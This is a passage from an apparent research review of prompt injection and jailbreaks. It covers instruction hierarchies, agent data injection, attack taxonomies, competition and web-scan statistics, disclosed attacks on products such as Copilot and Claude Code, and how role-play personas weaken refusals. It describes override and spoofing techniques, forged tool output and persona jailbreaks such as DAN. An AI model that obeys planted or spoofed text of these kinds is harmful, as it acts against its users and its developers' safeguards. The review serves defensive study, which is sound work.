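The museum's rule allows only replies about opening hours. A visitor's request for an answer in French narrows the allowed replies, so the model should follow both instructions. If a visitor demands the reply "BANANA", the model should ignore the demand because the rule doesn't allow that reply.

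To train this behaviour, Guo and colleagues wrote simple tasks with a trusted instruction that a short program could check, such as including a certain word in the reply. A second model then generated conflicting messages and revised them according to what had worked. This training raised GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 robustness tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. When human testers adapted their attacks to the model, it resisted them 88.2% of the time, up from 63.8%. Its score for general chat quality fell slightly.

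Guo and colleagues present the hierarchy as a protection against both jailbreaks and injections. It protects against jailbreaks when the system prompt contains a safety policy, because a harmful request then conflicts with a higher-ranked instruction. By Damianakis and Psounis's definitions, overriding that policy would also be an injection. The training tasks included no jailbreaks, because a program can't reliably judge them. But when the system prompt contained a safety policy, the share of unsafe replies still fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. So practice at ranking sources in harmless tasks also made the model refuse harmful requests more often, as one would expect if the two attacks share a weakness.

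Other researchers have extended the idea. The models in *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) learn to reason about which instruction has priority before they answer. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels, with separate ranks for the platform, the developer and each user's settings, so ten pairs of levels can conflict. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) describes how to generate training examples by running two conflicting text-processing instructions as programs.

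The scheme in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) allows any number of authority levels, even within one message, by writing each instruction's rank next to it as text. This is more flexible, but the model then has to judge authority from text, which an attacker can also write. A deployed version would need some way to stop attackers from adding their own ranks.

*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) changes a model's internal calculations while it runs, without retraining it. The method finds where text from a less trusted source dominates and reduces that text's influence. In controlled conflicts between roles, it raised obedience to the higher-ranking instruction from under 18% to as much as 92%. The models evidently had enough information to rank the two instructions correctly but made little use of it by default.

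This training helps, but more of it may not close one gap. A model has to identify the source of each instruction before it can apply the hierarchy correctly. If it mistakes planted text for a user's message, obeying the hierarchy means obeying the attacker. Edelman and colleagues make this point about their own attack, which depends on the model respecting the hierarchy. The review *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) similarly concludes that defences in general reduce the risk, but that some confusion will remain as long as trusted and untrusted text occupy the same context.

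### The comparison with SQL injection

In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison with SQL injection, which gave Willison his name for the attack, is dangerous because it suggests that developers can fix both problems the same way. Parameterised queries, the standard fix for SQL injection, ensure that a database never treats data as a command. A language model has no equivalent, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far.

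David C gives the example of a recruitment system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to approve him for interview, and the model does. He recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component with privileges that an outsider can always trick it into using. Developers should then limit the damage rather than count on preventing every trick.

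Models learn to distinguish data from instructions, and this stops many attacks, so it is a slight overstatement to say that they make no such distinction. But the learned distinction can fail depending on what the text says, because training can only approximate the separation that a database has by design.

Some researchers are trying to build the distinction into the model itself. In one proposal, the software would add a role marker to every token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token as it enters the network. The role would then be present throughout a message, and an attacker could not type the marker. *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) presents another design, which gives each role its own stream of tokens. The main aim was to let models read and write at the same time, but the design also shows that developers could change the single stream, a convention inherited from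 early chat models.

It's too early to say how much these designs would help. Edelman and colleagues report that several improved resistance to injection, but that nobody had tested them against imitation message boundaries. The model also still has to use what it reads. In the multi-stream design, the streams can influence one another so that a web page can inform an answer, and training would still have to determine what kind of influence the page may have.

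### Attacks that contain no instruction

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the attacker disguises planted text as trusted data, such as the name of an email's sender. This differs from the usual picture of data disguised as a command, because the planted text contains no instructions.

They divide what an agent reads into instructions I, trusted data D_T and untrusted data D_U. In an email, the sender's address is trusted because the mail service supplies it, while the body is untrusted because anyone can write it. The attacker embeds his text D_A in the untrusted part, written D_U ‖ D_A. An ordinary injection succeeds if the model responds roughly as though that text had been among its instructions:

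LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ‖ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I ‖ D_A, (D_T, D_U))

Agent data injection succeeds if the model responds as though the text had been among the trusted data:

LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ‖ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I, (D_T ‖ D_A, D_U))

Suppose the tourist office's page has official notices at the top and visitors' comments below. An attacker posts a comment, formatted so that the model reads part of it as an official notice that the museum is closed on Monday. When a visitor asks about Monday, the assistant says the museum is closed. It has followed the museum's rule and answered the visitor's question, but with information the attacker supplied. If the comment had claimed that the museum was closed without being formatted to look like an official notice, it would not be agent data injection.

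Choi and colleagues demonstrated the attack on real products. A fake product review got browser agents, including Claude in Chrome, to press "Buy Now" when they were trying to open more reviews. Coding agents ran a command recommended in a comment made to look like advice from a software project's maintainer. They also moved to merge a proposed code change they had never examined, because it came with a false record of a review. The coding agents asked their users for approval first, but the explanations they displayed relied on the same false information.

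The technique also requires less precision than SQL injection. Data formats use punctuation to separate fields, and a database attacker must supply exactly the right characters, whereas a language model often treats similar characters as separators too. In tests on GPT-5.2 with JSON, a common data format, several kinds of incorrect punctuation worked between 36% and 43% of the time. Removing everything that resembled the punctuation nearly stopped the attack, but it also destroyed text such as web addresses, and accuracy on ordinary tasks fell from above 80% to around 70%.

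All six models tested were vulnerable to data injections, with success rates of 31–43% on JSON and 33–100% on web page data. In a simulated agent running GPT-5.2, ordinary instruction injections succeeded in 0.2% of attempts and data injections in 49.1%. A guard classifier flagged 326 of 935 instruction injections and none of the 108 data injections. Both the sender's address and the body of an email arrive under the tool tag, so a model could follow the instruction hierarchy perfectly and still be vulnerable to data injections.

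Definitions of prompt injection also differ on whether to include agent data injection. Damianakis and Psounis require the model to treat the attacker's text as an instruction, which would exclude agent data injection. Choi and colleagues call it a form of indirect prompt injection, because the attacker uses the same route and also gets the agent to act against its user's wishes. Their usage seems preferable because the model makes the same kind of mistake about where a text came from, and only the role it wrongly assigns is different.

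Forged reasoning in a jailbreak gives the model a false record of conclusions it never reached, just as the fake review gives a coding agent a false record of a check it never made. The forged reasoning doesn't add a new request. Confusion between instructions and data is therefore too narrow a description of the shared weakness, because it leaves out both cases.

To use the attack, the attacker has to know how the agent formats its data. The version that misdirects clicks failed against OpenAI's Atlas browser, which labels page elements with random codes. Choi told the security news site The Hacker News that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had confirmed the attack was valid but had not told his team about any fix. The site knew of no public report of the attack being used outside research.

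Better tracking of sources would not deal with every harmful text either. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) distinguishes mistakes about who gave an instruction from manipulation of an agent's judgement, which doesn't require such a mistake. For example, an agent comparing products has to read reviews, and a dishonest review can mislead it even if it knows that a stranger wrote it.

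## Which techniques appear in both attacks

Most jailbreak techniques also appear in prompt injections, but some are far more common in one than in the other. When students in Rome tried to jailbreak a chatbot, about half of their conversations used a persona or some other fictional framing. In a prompt injection competition against an email assistant, only about 4% of the attack texts used anything similar. Such differences come partly from the attackers' goals and the defences they face, and partly from how researchers label and count attacks.

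### Six things an attacker can change

Damianakis and Psounis based their classification, PIAtlas, on six things a model has to do with an instruction it finds in its context: read the text, work out who wrote it, rank it against other instructions, weigh any reasons for complying, judge the request in light of the situation, and choose a form for its reply. This is a simplified account of how models behave, not of how they compute. Each decision depends on a different part of the text, and an attacker can change any part without changing the request. These six parts define PIAtlas's six classes, which contain 34 techniques and 131 more specific forms.

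Instruction manipulation changes the instruction. It exploits the fact that models are trained to follow instructions and don't separate them well from data. An attacker might cancel the museum's rule, add BANANA as an extra step in answering the visitor's question, or state as fact that the assistant always replies BANANA. A bare command also belongs in this class.

Structural spoofing makes text seem to come from a different source, exploiting the trust that models learn to place in a conversation's format. The attacker might add a fake role tag, a fake tool result or an invented earlier turn in which the assistant has already said BANANA. Damianakis and Psounis also put forged reasoning in this class, which fits Ye and colleagues' finding that forged reasoning works through its style rather than its arguments. Text disguised as trusted data belongs here too. One example is the visitor's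 comment made to look like an official notice, although Damianakis and Psounis's definition of injection excludes that attack.

Obfuscation makes text harder for defences to inspect. It works because defences mostly check plain English, while the model can also read text in other forms. Obfuscation includes encodings, misspellings, translation, rewording, padding, text split into pieces, and meaningless strings that an automated search has found to work.

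In social engineering, the attacker gives the model a reason to comply, such as a claim that the museum's director has approved the reply or that a visitor will miss a train without it. Models learn from human writing, in which people often give in to authority, flattery or deadlines, and developers then train the models to be helpful.

Scenario framing changes the context of a request. The attacker can give the model a persona, set the request in a story or game, or claim that the model is running in a special mode. This exploits the link between a model's trained behaviour and its usual role as an assistant.

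Output coercion restricts the form of the reply. The attacker might dictate its first words, forbid a refusal, or demand a format that allows only a chosen word, such as "BANANA". Each new token depends on the ones before it, so once a reply has passed the point where the model would have refused, the model tends to continue.

A phrase's class depends on which part of the text it changes. Claiming in prose to be the museum's developer is social engineering, while adding a fake developer tag is structural spoofing. Arguing against refusal is also social engineering, but forbidding refusal is output coercion. White text on a white page belongs to no class, because hiding text from people is a delivery method and the model still reads ordinary text. Invisible characters count as obfuscation if they reach the model.

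To check whether six classes were enough, Damianakis and Psounis went through 1,488 categories from 44 earlier classifications. They matched 779 to at least one class and found that the rest described something other than how an attack is constructed, such as the attacker's goal. None required a seventh class. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because any instruction that fits nowhere else counts as instruction manipulation, so an attack that worked in a seventh way would still receive a label. They call six a working approximation and accept that merging social engineering with scenario framing would be reasonable.

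### Seven families of jailbreak

In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) sorted jailbreaks by how they get around a model's safeguards. They refined their list during an exercise in which 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome each had two hours to attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. The attacks succeeded in 185 of 1,364 conversations. The table gives the success rate for each family of jailbreaks and the PIAtlas classes that Damianakis and Psounis mainly matched it to.

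| Jailbreak family | Examples | Main PIAtlas classes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fictional scenarios | Personas, stories, claims of research | Scenario framing, social engineering | 15.1% |
| Privilege escalation | Administrator modes, commands in capitals | Scenario framing, social engineering, instruction manipulation | 11.0% |
| Persuasion | Authority, emotion, urgency, repetition | Social engineering, instruction manipulation | 14.4% |
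| Cognitive overload | Distracting tasks, puzzles, very long prompts | Obfuscation, instruction manipulation | 13.1% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | Misspellings, Base64, rare languages | Obfuscation | 9.4% |
| Goal conflict | Required openings, bans on refusal, cancelled instructions | Instruction manipulation, output coercion | 11.9% |
| Data poisoning | Examples of compliance, false facts, gradual escalation | Structural spoofing, social engineering | 17.2% |

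"Data poisoning" here means corrupting the conversation, not the model's training data.

All seven jailbreak families have counterparts among the injection classes, but one injection class, structural spoofing, has no jailbreak family of its own. Pieces of it appear under other headings, such as invented conversation history under goal conflict. Damianakis and Psounis compared 29 earlier schemes in detail and found a category for it in only eight, including MITRE's ATLAS but neither NIST's taxonomy nor OWASP's entry. One likely reason it has no jailbreak family is that a person jailbreaking a chatbot already speaks as the user, whereas text in an email has no authority until the attacker fakes some. But forged reasoning, a form of structural spoofing, also worked very well in Ye and colleagues' chat test, so the lack of a family doesn't mean that spoofing fails in jailbreaks.

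The exercise in Rome included both kinds of attack, although Giarrusso and colleagues call them all jailbreaks. In three of the nine tasks, students had to break an arbitrary rule in the system prompt, reveal a hidden word, or extract parts of the prompt. These are prompt injections by Damianakis and Psounis's definitions.

DAN prompts succeeded in 7 of 22 conversations, and at least once on each of the four tasks where students tried them. Two of these tasks asked for harmful information, and the other two for the hidden word and the system prompt. The same technique therefore worked as both a jailbreak and an injection against the same model. Seven successes are too few to show whether it worked better as one or the other. Harmless-looking pretexts, such as a claim that the request was for research, were the only technique to succeed at least once on all nine tasks.

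Most conversations combined several techniques. Prefix injection, which plants false conversation history or requires the reply to open with a certain phrase, succeeded 31.1% of the time when combined with other techniques. When students paired it with a request that mixed harmful and legitimate goals, they succeeded in 6 of 20 conversations. Requests that used no technique succeeded 6.4% of the time.

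These rates don't isolate the effect of each technique, because the students chose which to use on each task and the tasks differed greatly in difficulty. Breaking the arbitrary rule succeeded 48% of the time, for example, so any technique that students favoured for that task will look better than it is. Minerva is also much smaller than the models behind commercial chatbots.

### Using the list to detect jailbreaks

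Giarrusso and colleagues also tested whether their taxonomy helps a model recognise attacks. They showed GPT-5 the user's side of 91 conversations and asked whether the user was attempting a jailbreak. GPT-5 detected 65.9% of the attacks without the taxonomy and 78.0% with it in the prompt. With the taxonomy, it caught 13 attacks it had missed but missed two it had caught. It missed another 18 both times.

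All 91 conversations were successful attacks, so the test could not measure false alarms. A longer list of suspicious techniques may have made GPT-5 more likely to flag any conversation as an attack. GPT-5 was also poor at naming the techniques, identifying an average of 22% of the correct families without the taxonomy and 26% with it.

Giarrusso and colleagues left the three tasks involving the system prompt out of the test because they considered malicious intent too subjective to judge there. This is a real difficulty in detecting injections, since a visitor's request for the word BANANA looks innocent unless the detector has been given the museum's rule against it. The improvement from 65.9% to 78.0% therefore measures only the detection of jailbreaks, not injections.

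### Constructions that crossed over

Personas, bans on refusing and meaningless strings came from jailbreak research, but in injections they sometimes serve a slightly different purpose. In a jailbreak, a ban on refusing is meant to suppress the model's safety training. One template in BrowseSafe, a benchmark for AI browsers, instead targets a safeguard of the application by forbidding the agent to ask its user for confirmation.

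Meaningless strings work similarly in both attacks. Attackers find them by running a program that repeatedly changes the characters and keeps the changes that make the desired reply more likely. In a well-known jailbreak method, the desired reply begins by agreeing to the request. Other researchers have used the same kind of search for prompt injection, to find strings that make a model carry out planted instructions.

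Overriding a task or adding to it is mainly an injection technique, since the model must already have a task. A template from AgentDojo, the simulated office used in earlier experiments, is written as a message from the user and asks the agent to do one more thing before it starts the original job. Fake tool results also require an agent that uses tools. But attackers use override language in jailbreaks too, to target the model's safety rules. The students in Rome told Minerva to ignore earlier instructions or guidelines in 244 combined attacks.

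Gradual escalation is harder in an indirect injection than in a jailbreak. A jailbreaker can begin with an innocent question, read the answer and decide how far to go next. Someone who plants text on the tourist office's page usually can't see the assistant's reply or send a follow-up. The attacker can write an invented conversation into the page, but its text stays the same whatever the assistant does.

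### How often injections use each class

To count constructions, Damianakis and Psounis merged twenty public datasets into one corpus. After removing exact duplicates, which made up almost half of the records, they had 444,498 attack instructions. The corpus is less varied than its size suggests, because about half of the instructions come from Gandalf and Mosscap, two games by the security company Lakera, and a third of them come from LLMail-Inject, the competition to attack an email assistant.

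Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, labelled only 8,663 texts and quoted the words that justified each label. The texts are templates, in which a placeholder replaces the wording of the request. The curated group contains 4,663 templates from 13 benchmarks, and the other 4,000 are a random sample from part of LLMail-Inject.

To check the model's labels, the first author labelled 300 templates without seeing its answers. Their agreement score was 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques, where 1 is perfect. He and the model gave exactly the same classes to 87.3% of the templates, but exactly the same techniques to only 56%. The figures for classes are therefore fairly reliable, and those for individual techniques less so. He was the only human judge and had helped write the taxonomy, so the check doesn't show whether outsiders would apply it the same way.

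The median curated template uses two classes and three techniques. Since nearly every template counts as instruction manipulation, a typical one combines that class with one other. Only about a quarter use more than two classes, and none uses all six. The most common pairs join instruction manipulation with structural spoofing (1,633 templates), social engineering (1,360) or scenario framing (626). Obfuscation and output coercion almost never appear alone. Personas and output coercion, a familiar combination in jailbreaks, appear together in 75 templates, 61 of which come from injection benchmarks.

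Damianakis and Psounis then tested whether a program could recover the constructions without the labels. They converted each template into a list of numbers representing its rhetorical strategy, and grouped similar lists together. Within a benchmark, two templates with the same techniques landed in the same group 98% of the time, compared with 39% for templates with different techniques. Across benchmarks, templates with the same techniques landed together only 0.3% of the time, far less often than random pairs, so each benchmark's style evidently had a large effect. A detector trained on one benchmark could learn that style instead of the construction, although this experiment didn't test detectors.

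### What changes when attackers face a defence

The attackers in LLMail-Inject wrote emails intended to make a simulated assistant use its email tool without permission. They could see how its defences responded and revise their attacks. The defences included classifiers, markings around untrusted text, a detector for changes in the model's task, and a second model acting as a judge. The competition therefore shows how attackers adapt, whereas most of the benchmarks are fixed lists of texts.

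The middle column below excludes Agent Security Bench because this one benchmark supplies 2,000 of the 4,663 curated templates by combining only five wordings with 400 tool names. None of those 2,000 templates uses obfuscation, social engineering, scenario framing or output coercion. The column's figures are the counts that Damianakis and Psounis published, minus the templates from Agent Security Bench.

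| Class | All curated templates | Without Agent Security Bench | LLMail-Inject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing | 35% | 32% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | 5% | 9% | 69% |
| Social engineering | 29% | 52% | 67% |
| Scenario framing | 14% | 24% | 4% |
| Output coercion | 8% | 15% | 12% |

The adaptive attackers used structural spoofing and obfuscation much more often than the attacks in any set of benchmarks did. The difference in social engineering mostly disappears when the one repetitive benchmark is excluded. Correcting for the human labels also lowers the share of competition attacks that use obfuscation to 63% and the share that use social engineering to 59%, but the gap in obfuscation remains large.

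Both increases make sense because an attacker has to get the planted email past a classifier, which is a reason to disguise it, and then convince the assistant that the command inside came from someone with authority. Competitors reported imitating the tokens that mark the end of a tool's output, adding fake emails, and copying the format of the judge's verdicts. These techniques are meant to make text inside the email look like it belongs to a more trusted part of the context.

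Scenario framing fell from 14% to 4%, perhaps because safety training doesn't teach models to refuse actions like using an email tool. A persona may be more useful when the model objects to the request itself. But the benchmark figure is also uncertain, because BrowseSafe supplies about 550 of the roughly 630 curated templates with scenario framing. The two percentages therefore largely compare one browser benchmark with one email competition.

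The figures also count attempts whether or not they worked, and only 1.4% of the distinct submissions to LLMail-Inject succeeded. Damianakis and Psounis pooled different defences and scenarios, and warn that their finding rests on one competition.

Even so, the comparison shows a gap in how researchers test defences. Four agent benchmarks (AgentDojo, InjecAgent, Agent Security Bench and AgentDyn) each use only two to four of the six classes, and none has a template with scenario framing. A defence that does well on them may never have been tested against a persona, and most of their templates do little to test it on disguised text. Only two small sources in the curated group, with 154 and 20 templates, cover all six classes with genuine injections. Agent-SafetyBench also covers all six, but only because 20 of its 24 templates are jailbreaks such as DAN.

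### Injections on live websites

Attack texts on ordinary websites look quite different from those in the competition. In March 2026, Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, published an analysis of injections that its systems had detected on web pages. Unit 42 classifies the wording of these attacks under "jailbreak methods", although they are all indirect prompt injections. It uses the term to mean roughly what PIAtlas calls construction.

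Unit 42 labelled 85.2% of the methods as social engineering. Syntax injection, in which an attacker tries to break out of a data format and add false entries, accounted for 7.0%. Multilingual instructions, split text and garbled text together made up less than 6%. At first sight, attackers on the web rarely use the obfuscation that was so common in LLMail-Inject.

Much of this contrast comes from differences in labeling. Unit 42's "social engineering" label covers DAN-style personas and claims that the model is in "developer mode", which PIAtlas counts as scenario framing. The label also seems to cover bare commands. All 12 example cases carry it, including a web page with a hidden comment that tells the model to ignore its instructions and print "cabbage" five million times. The comment contains no reason to comply and no claim of authority, so PIAtlas would count it only as instruction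 manipulation. The 85.2% therefore can't be compared directly with PIAtlas's figures for social engineering or used to estimate how common personas are.

The targets also differ. Someone who adds a hidden line to a website usually doesn't know which model will read it or whether any defence stands in the way, and gets no feedback, so they have little reason to work on a disguise. Many of the people who add such lines weren't trying very hard to do damage either. The most common aim, at 28.6%, was to make a model produce irrelevant output, which Unit 42 regards as playful or protective.

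One of its cases supports this explanation. In December 2025, Unit 42 reported a page selling "military glasses" and designed to get an AI reviewer to approve a scam advertisement. The page's author expected a checker and disguised the instructions far more heavily than in the other examples. The page contained 24 injection attempts, using methods that included lookalike letters, invisible characters, reversed text, nested encodings and instructions in several languages. Some of its code labelled the methods as numbered layers. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had fooled a deployed advertisement checker.

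Differences in detection may add to the contrast. A system that scans the web counts only the injections it recognises, and plain commands are easier to recognise than disguised ones, whereas competition organisers receive every submission. Nobody has measured how much this affects the web figures. Unit 42 also belongs to a company that sells protection against these attacks, and its analysis gives no sample size, so its percentages are best taken as a rough indication of what one vendor's tools found.

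Other scans show how common injections are, but not how people write them. Damianakis and Psounis cite one that found over 12,000 injections among 1.2 billion web addresses, or about one in 100,000. They also cite an April 2026 Google post that reported a 32% rise in malicious injections on the web between November 2025 and February 2026. A percentage rise is little help in judging the overall danger without the starting number.

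### Attacks on real products

Damianakis and Psounis examined 13 publicly disclosed attacks on AI products from 2024 to 2026, most of them demonstrations by security researchers. All 13 used instruction manipulation, and none used more than three classes of technique. Five used structural spoofing. Social engineering, scenario framing and output coercion each appeared in two attacks, and obfuscation appeared in one. Documented variants add one case each of structural spoofing and obfuscation.

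Neither case of scenario framing used a persona. In one, a PDF contained a false claim that Anthropic's Claude, which was operating a computer, was in a sandbox for security testing. In the other, a project's issue comments contained a message to a coding agent that its environment was safe. These claims resemble the special modes of early jailbreaks, but they change the model's view of its surroundings rather than of its identity.

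An attack on OpenClaw, an AI agent, used the forgeries from the laboratory experiments almost unchanged. A web page imitated the agent's control sequences, then supplied a fake user message and fake reasoning to get it to run a command. EchoLeak, a subtler attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, used an email that addressed its instructions to the human recipient and presented them as routine steps, so the classifier meant to detect commands to an AI missed them. The email also used compliance as a pretext for not mentioning the email.

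In many of the 13 cases, the clever part was how the instruction was delivered. The attack on Perplexity's Comet browser hid a plain instruction behind a spoiler tag on Reddit. CamoLeak used a hidden comment on a proposed code change to instruct GitHub Copilot Chat to answer with one image per letter, and the image requests leaked private data one character at a time.

The scarcity of obfuscation among the 13 attacks means that, on these products, a plainly worded instruction was often enough once the attacker had found a way to deliver it. It doesn't mean that a defence can ignore obfuscation, because the set is small and leans towards products connected to tools, and a researcher who wants to prove that a product is vulnerable can stop at the first text that works.

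## Role-play framing

Role-play framing, which Damianakis and Psounis call scenario framing, keeps the request the same but changes the situation in which the model evaluates it. Some of the best-known jailbreaks use it, but how much it helps a prompt injection depends on what would otherwise stop the model from complying.

### What counts as role-play

Damianakis and Psounis count text as role-play only if it changes the model's own identity or situation, though people often use the term for any attack that involves pretending. Under the narrower definition, a human who claims to be the museum's director is using social engineering. A fake system tag is structural spoofing, and if it also introduces a persona, the sentence belongs to both classes.

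A persona, unlike a role tag, is a character for the model to play in its reply. It can work even when the model correctly attributes every word to the user, whereas the forged reasoning described by Ye and colleagues depends on the model mistaking who wrote the text.

An espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 falls near the boundary between role-play and social engineering. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a group it calls GTG-1002, which it assessed to be Chinese and state-sponsored. The group used the coding agent Claude Code against about thirty organisations. The operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and told Claude that the work was defensive testing. Anthropic described this as role-play, but by Damianakis and Psounis's rules it was social engineering, because the operators lied about themselves and their purpose and didn't give Claude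 a new identity. It was also a jailbreak rather than an injection, since the operators were Claude's users and wanted help that Claude is trained to refuse.

Scenario framing can be hard to separate from false claims about who someone works for. Damianakis and Psounis count the PDF with the false sandbox claim as scenario framing, because it misdescribed the model's surroundings, but both kinds of lie make a harmful action look authorised. The distinction is still useful, because a developer could check someone's employer outside the conversation, whereas a persona makes no factual claim to check.

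Role-play framing has several forms. A persona gives the model another identity, so the museum's assistant might become a parrot that knows one word. A special mode changes the rules, for example by announcing a display test in which the assistant prints BANANA. Fiction and hypotheticals put the request in an imagined world, such as a scene in which a museum guide answers every question with the name of a fruit. A game can make printing BANANA the winning move. Damianakis and Psounis classify special modes as personas and list simulations, such as asking the model to act as a computer terminal, separately.

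Giarrusso and colleagues found that role-play was the most frequent component of combined attacks in the Rome exercise. It occurred 331 times, 240 of them in a variant they call "Virtual AI".

### Competing objectives

The oldest detailed explanation of why role-play works in jailbreaks is the idea of competing objectives, which Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed in *Jailbroken*. Developers train a chatbot to predict text, to follow instructions and to be safe. These aims usually agree, but an attacker can write a prompt in which refusing would go against the model's training to predict text or follow instructions.

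The DAN jailbreak uses role-play to discourage refusals in two ways. It gives many detailed instructions for playing the character, which a model trained to follow instructions tends to obey. It also asks the model to begin its replies with the character's name. In ordinary text, a line that begins with a character's name continues in that character's voice, so pretraining makes a sudden refusal unlikely.

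Wei and colleagues argue that larger models won't remove this conflict, because it comes from what training rewards. Their example is InstructGPT, an OpenAI model whose training method GPT-4 built on. Its training penalized moving too far from the base model's predictions and getting worse at predicting ordinary text. Even safety training therefore had to balance safety against behavior learned in pretraining.

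The most direct tests of this explanation used required openings rather than personas. On 32 harmful requests, GPT-4 gave an on-topic answer 22% of the time when told to begin with an enthusiastic phrase, and 6% of the time when told to begin with "Hello!" The wording of the opening evidently mattered, as the explanation predicts, but this doesn't show how much of a persona's effect comes from the same conflict.

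The same experiments included popular role-play prompts from a jailbreak-sharing website. One of them, AIM, succeeded on 97% of the requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% with GPT-4, but failed every time on Anthropic's Claude v1.3. Some evidence suggests that Anthropic had trained Claude specifically against harmful role-play, and the model refused even a harmless control request inside these role-play prompts. But for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the other attacks worked on Claude.

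These results, like Shen and colleagues' success rates on GPT-3.5, are now mostly of historical interest. But the contrast with Claude shows that even in 2023, the effect of a famous persona depended heavily on how the developer had trained the model.

### The assistant as a character

Another explanation is that refusing is part of a character the model plays. A pretrained model can write as many characters, and later training teaches it to play one, the helpful and harmless assistant. If refusals belong to that character, a prompt that assigns a different persona can weaken them by moving the model away from the assistant.

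In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this character in the activations, or internal numbers, of three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). They chose 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and wrote five system prompts for each. Under each prompt, they asked 240 questions that different characters would answer differently, which gave 1,200 replies per role. They discarded replies in which the model didn't play the part, then averaged the activations over the rest to get a vector for each role.

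Next they looked for the directions in which these vectors differed most. The leading direction was nearly the same in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. Bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters lay towards one end, and reviewers and consultants towards the other. The default assistant was almost at the consultants' extreme. Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis as

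v = (mean activation of the default assistant) − (mean of the role vectors).

A reply's position along v indicates how close the model is to its usual character.

A test of whether the axis affects jailbreaks used persona prompts that Shah and colleagues built in 2023, with 1,100 sampled pairs of a persona and a harmful question. The three models gave harmful replies 0.5% to 4.5% of the time with the question alone, and 65.3% to 88.5% of the time with the persona in the system prompt. Adding a multiple of v to the activations, which pushes the model towards the assistant, greatly reduced the harmful replies. The model usually still answered, but harmlessly. This is better evidence than a correlation because only the activations were changed.

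Unlike DAN, some of the personas, such as an extremist who promotes violence, held the harmful view themselves. They supplied a motive as well as a release from the rules, which may have made them more effective than a persona that only claims to have no restrictions.

Distance from the assistant is also only part of the explanation. In another experiment, the model answered an unrelated question in one of the 275 roles, then received a harmful one. The further its first answer lay from the assistant, the more often it gave a harmful reply, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52, which leave most of the variation unexplained. For example, an angel and a demon lay about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies. Models whose first answers lay near the assistant's end of the axis rarely gave harmful replies.

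Lu and colleagues also tried to hold the models in character. Their method, activation capping, sets a minimum τ for the position along the axis and changes each activation h as follows:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of h along the axis. If it is at least τ, h stays the same. If it is lower, the formula adds enough of v to raise it to τ. In Qwen and Llama, this reduced harmful replies to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% with no loss on four tests of ability. Many of the attacks still succeeded, but the result supports the idea that a persona works partly by moving the model out of its usual character.

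Models can also drift away from the assistant character without an attack. In simulated conversations, they did so when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature, but stayed close to it when the conversation was about code.

### Which part of the frame does the work

The competing-objectives and assistant-character explanations are compatible, but they suggest different remedies. Strengthening refusal should be enough if role-play only outweighs it, but a defense would also have to address the persona if role-play changes the assistant's character as well.

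*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) tested this on Falcon-Mamba-7B, which isn't a transformer. Earlier research had found a direction in models' activations that controls refusal. Strengthening it reduced the success rate of fictional framing to 16.5% and of required openings to 5.0%. The same treatment only halved the success rate of personas, and stronger settings made the model produce garbled text. Strengthening refusal while also removing a separate persona direction reduced the success rate of personas to 17.5%, and the refusals were coherent. The combined treatment worked only partly on a transformer. Still, the results suggest that stories and personas work differently, although people call both role-play.

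In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) divided role-play prompts into parts to see which ones mattered. They wrote four frames that presented a harmful request as professional work, such as military intelligence or the analysis of a historical case. Each frame had a persona, a scenario, and a closing section with the task and rules for the answer. Across four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two sets of requests, average refusal rates fell from 41.0–99.4% without the frames to 0–10.4% with them. For three of the models, the plain prompts had a short system message that the framed ones lacked, so the role-play may not account for the whole drop.

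A separate experiment kept the system message constant and tested every combination of the three parts. Adding the scenario to the closing instructions raised harmful compliance by 38.4 percentage points on average, and adding the closing instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7. Adding the persona to both raised it by only 12.4 points.

This seems to conflict with the importance of personas in the other two studies, but those studies used different personas. Lu and colleagues noticed that models given jobs similar to the assistant's, such as researcher or lawyer, usually did the work but still called themselves AI systems. An intelligence analyst may likewise be too similar to the assistant to have much effect, whereas an extremist or an AI without rules is very different from it. Nobody has yet compared the two kinds of persona in the same frames.

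The experiments also showed that role-play doesn't hide the harm from the model. Chowdhury and colleagues paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and measured the average difference between the model's activations for the two. If r is this difference without role-play and δ is the difference with it, the score

ρ = ⟨δ, r⟩ / ‖r‖²

shows how much of the original distinction remains. A score near 1 means nearly all of it, and a score near 0 almost none. In three models, when role-play had overcome a refusal, the score was 0.75 to 0.80 over the words of the request, but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the tokens that introduce the model's reply. When the model still refused despite the role-play, the score at those tokens was 0.26 to 0.30. So the model still distinguished the harmful request from the harmless one, but the distinction had much less influence where the reply began.

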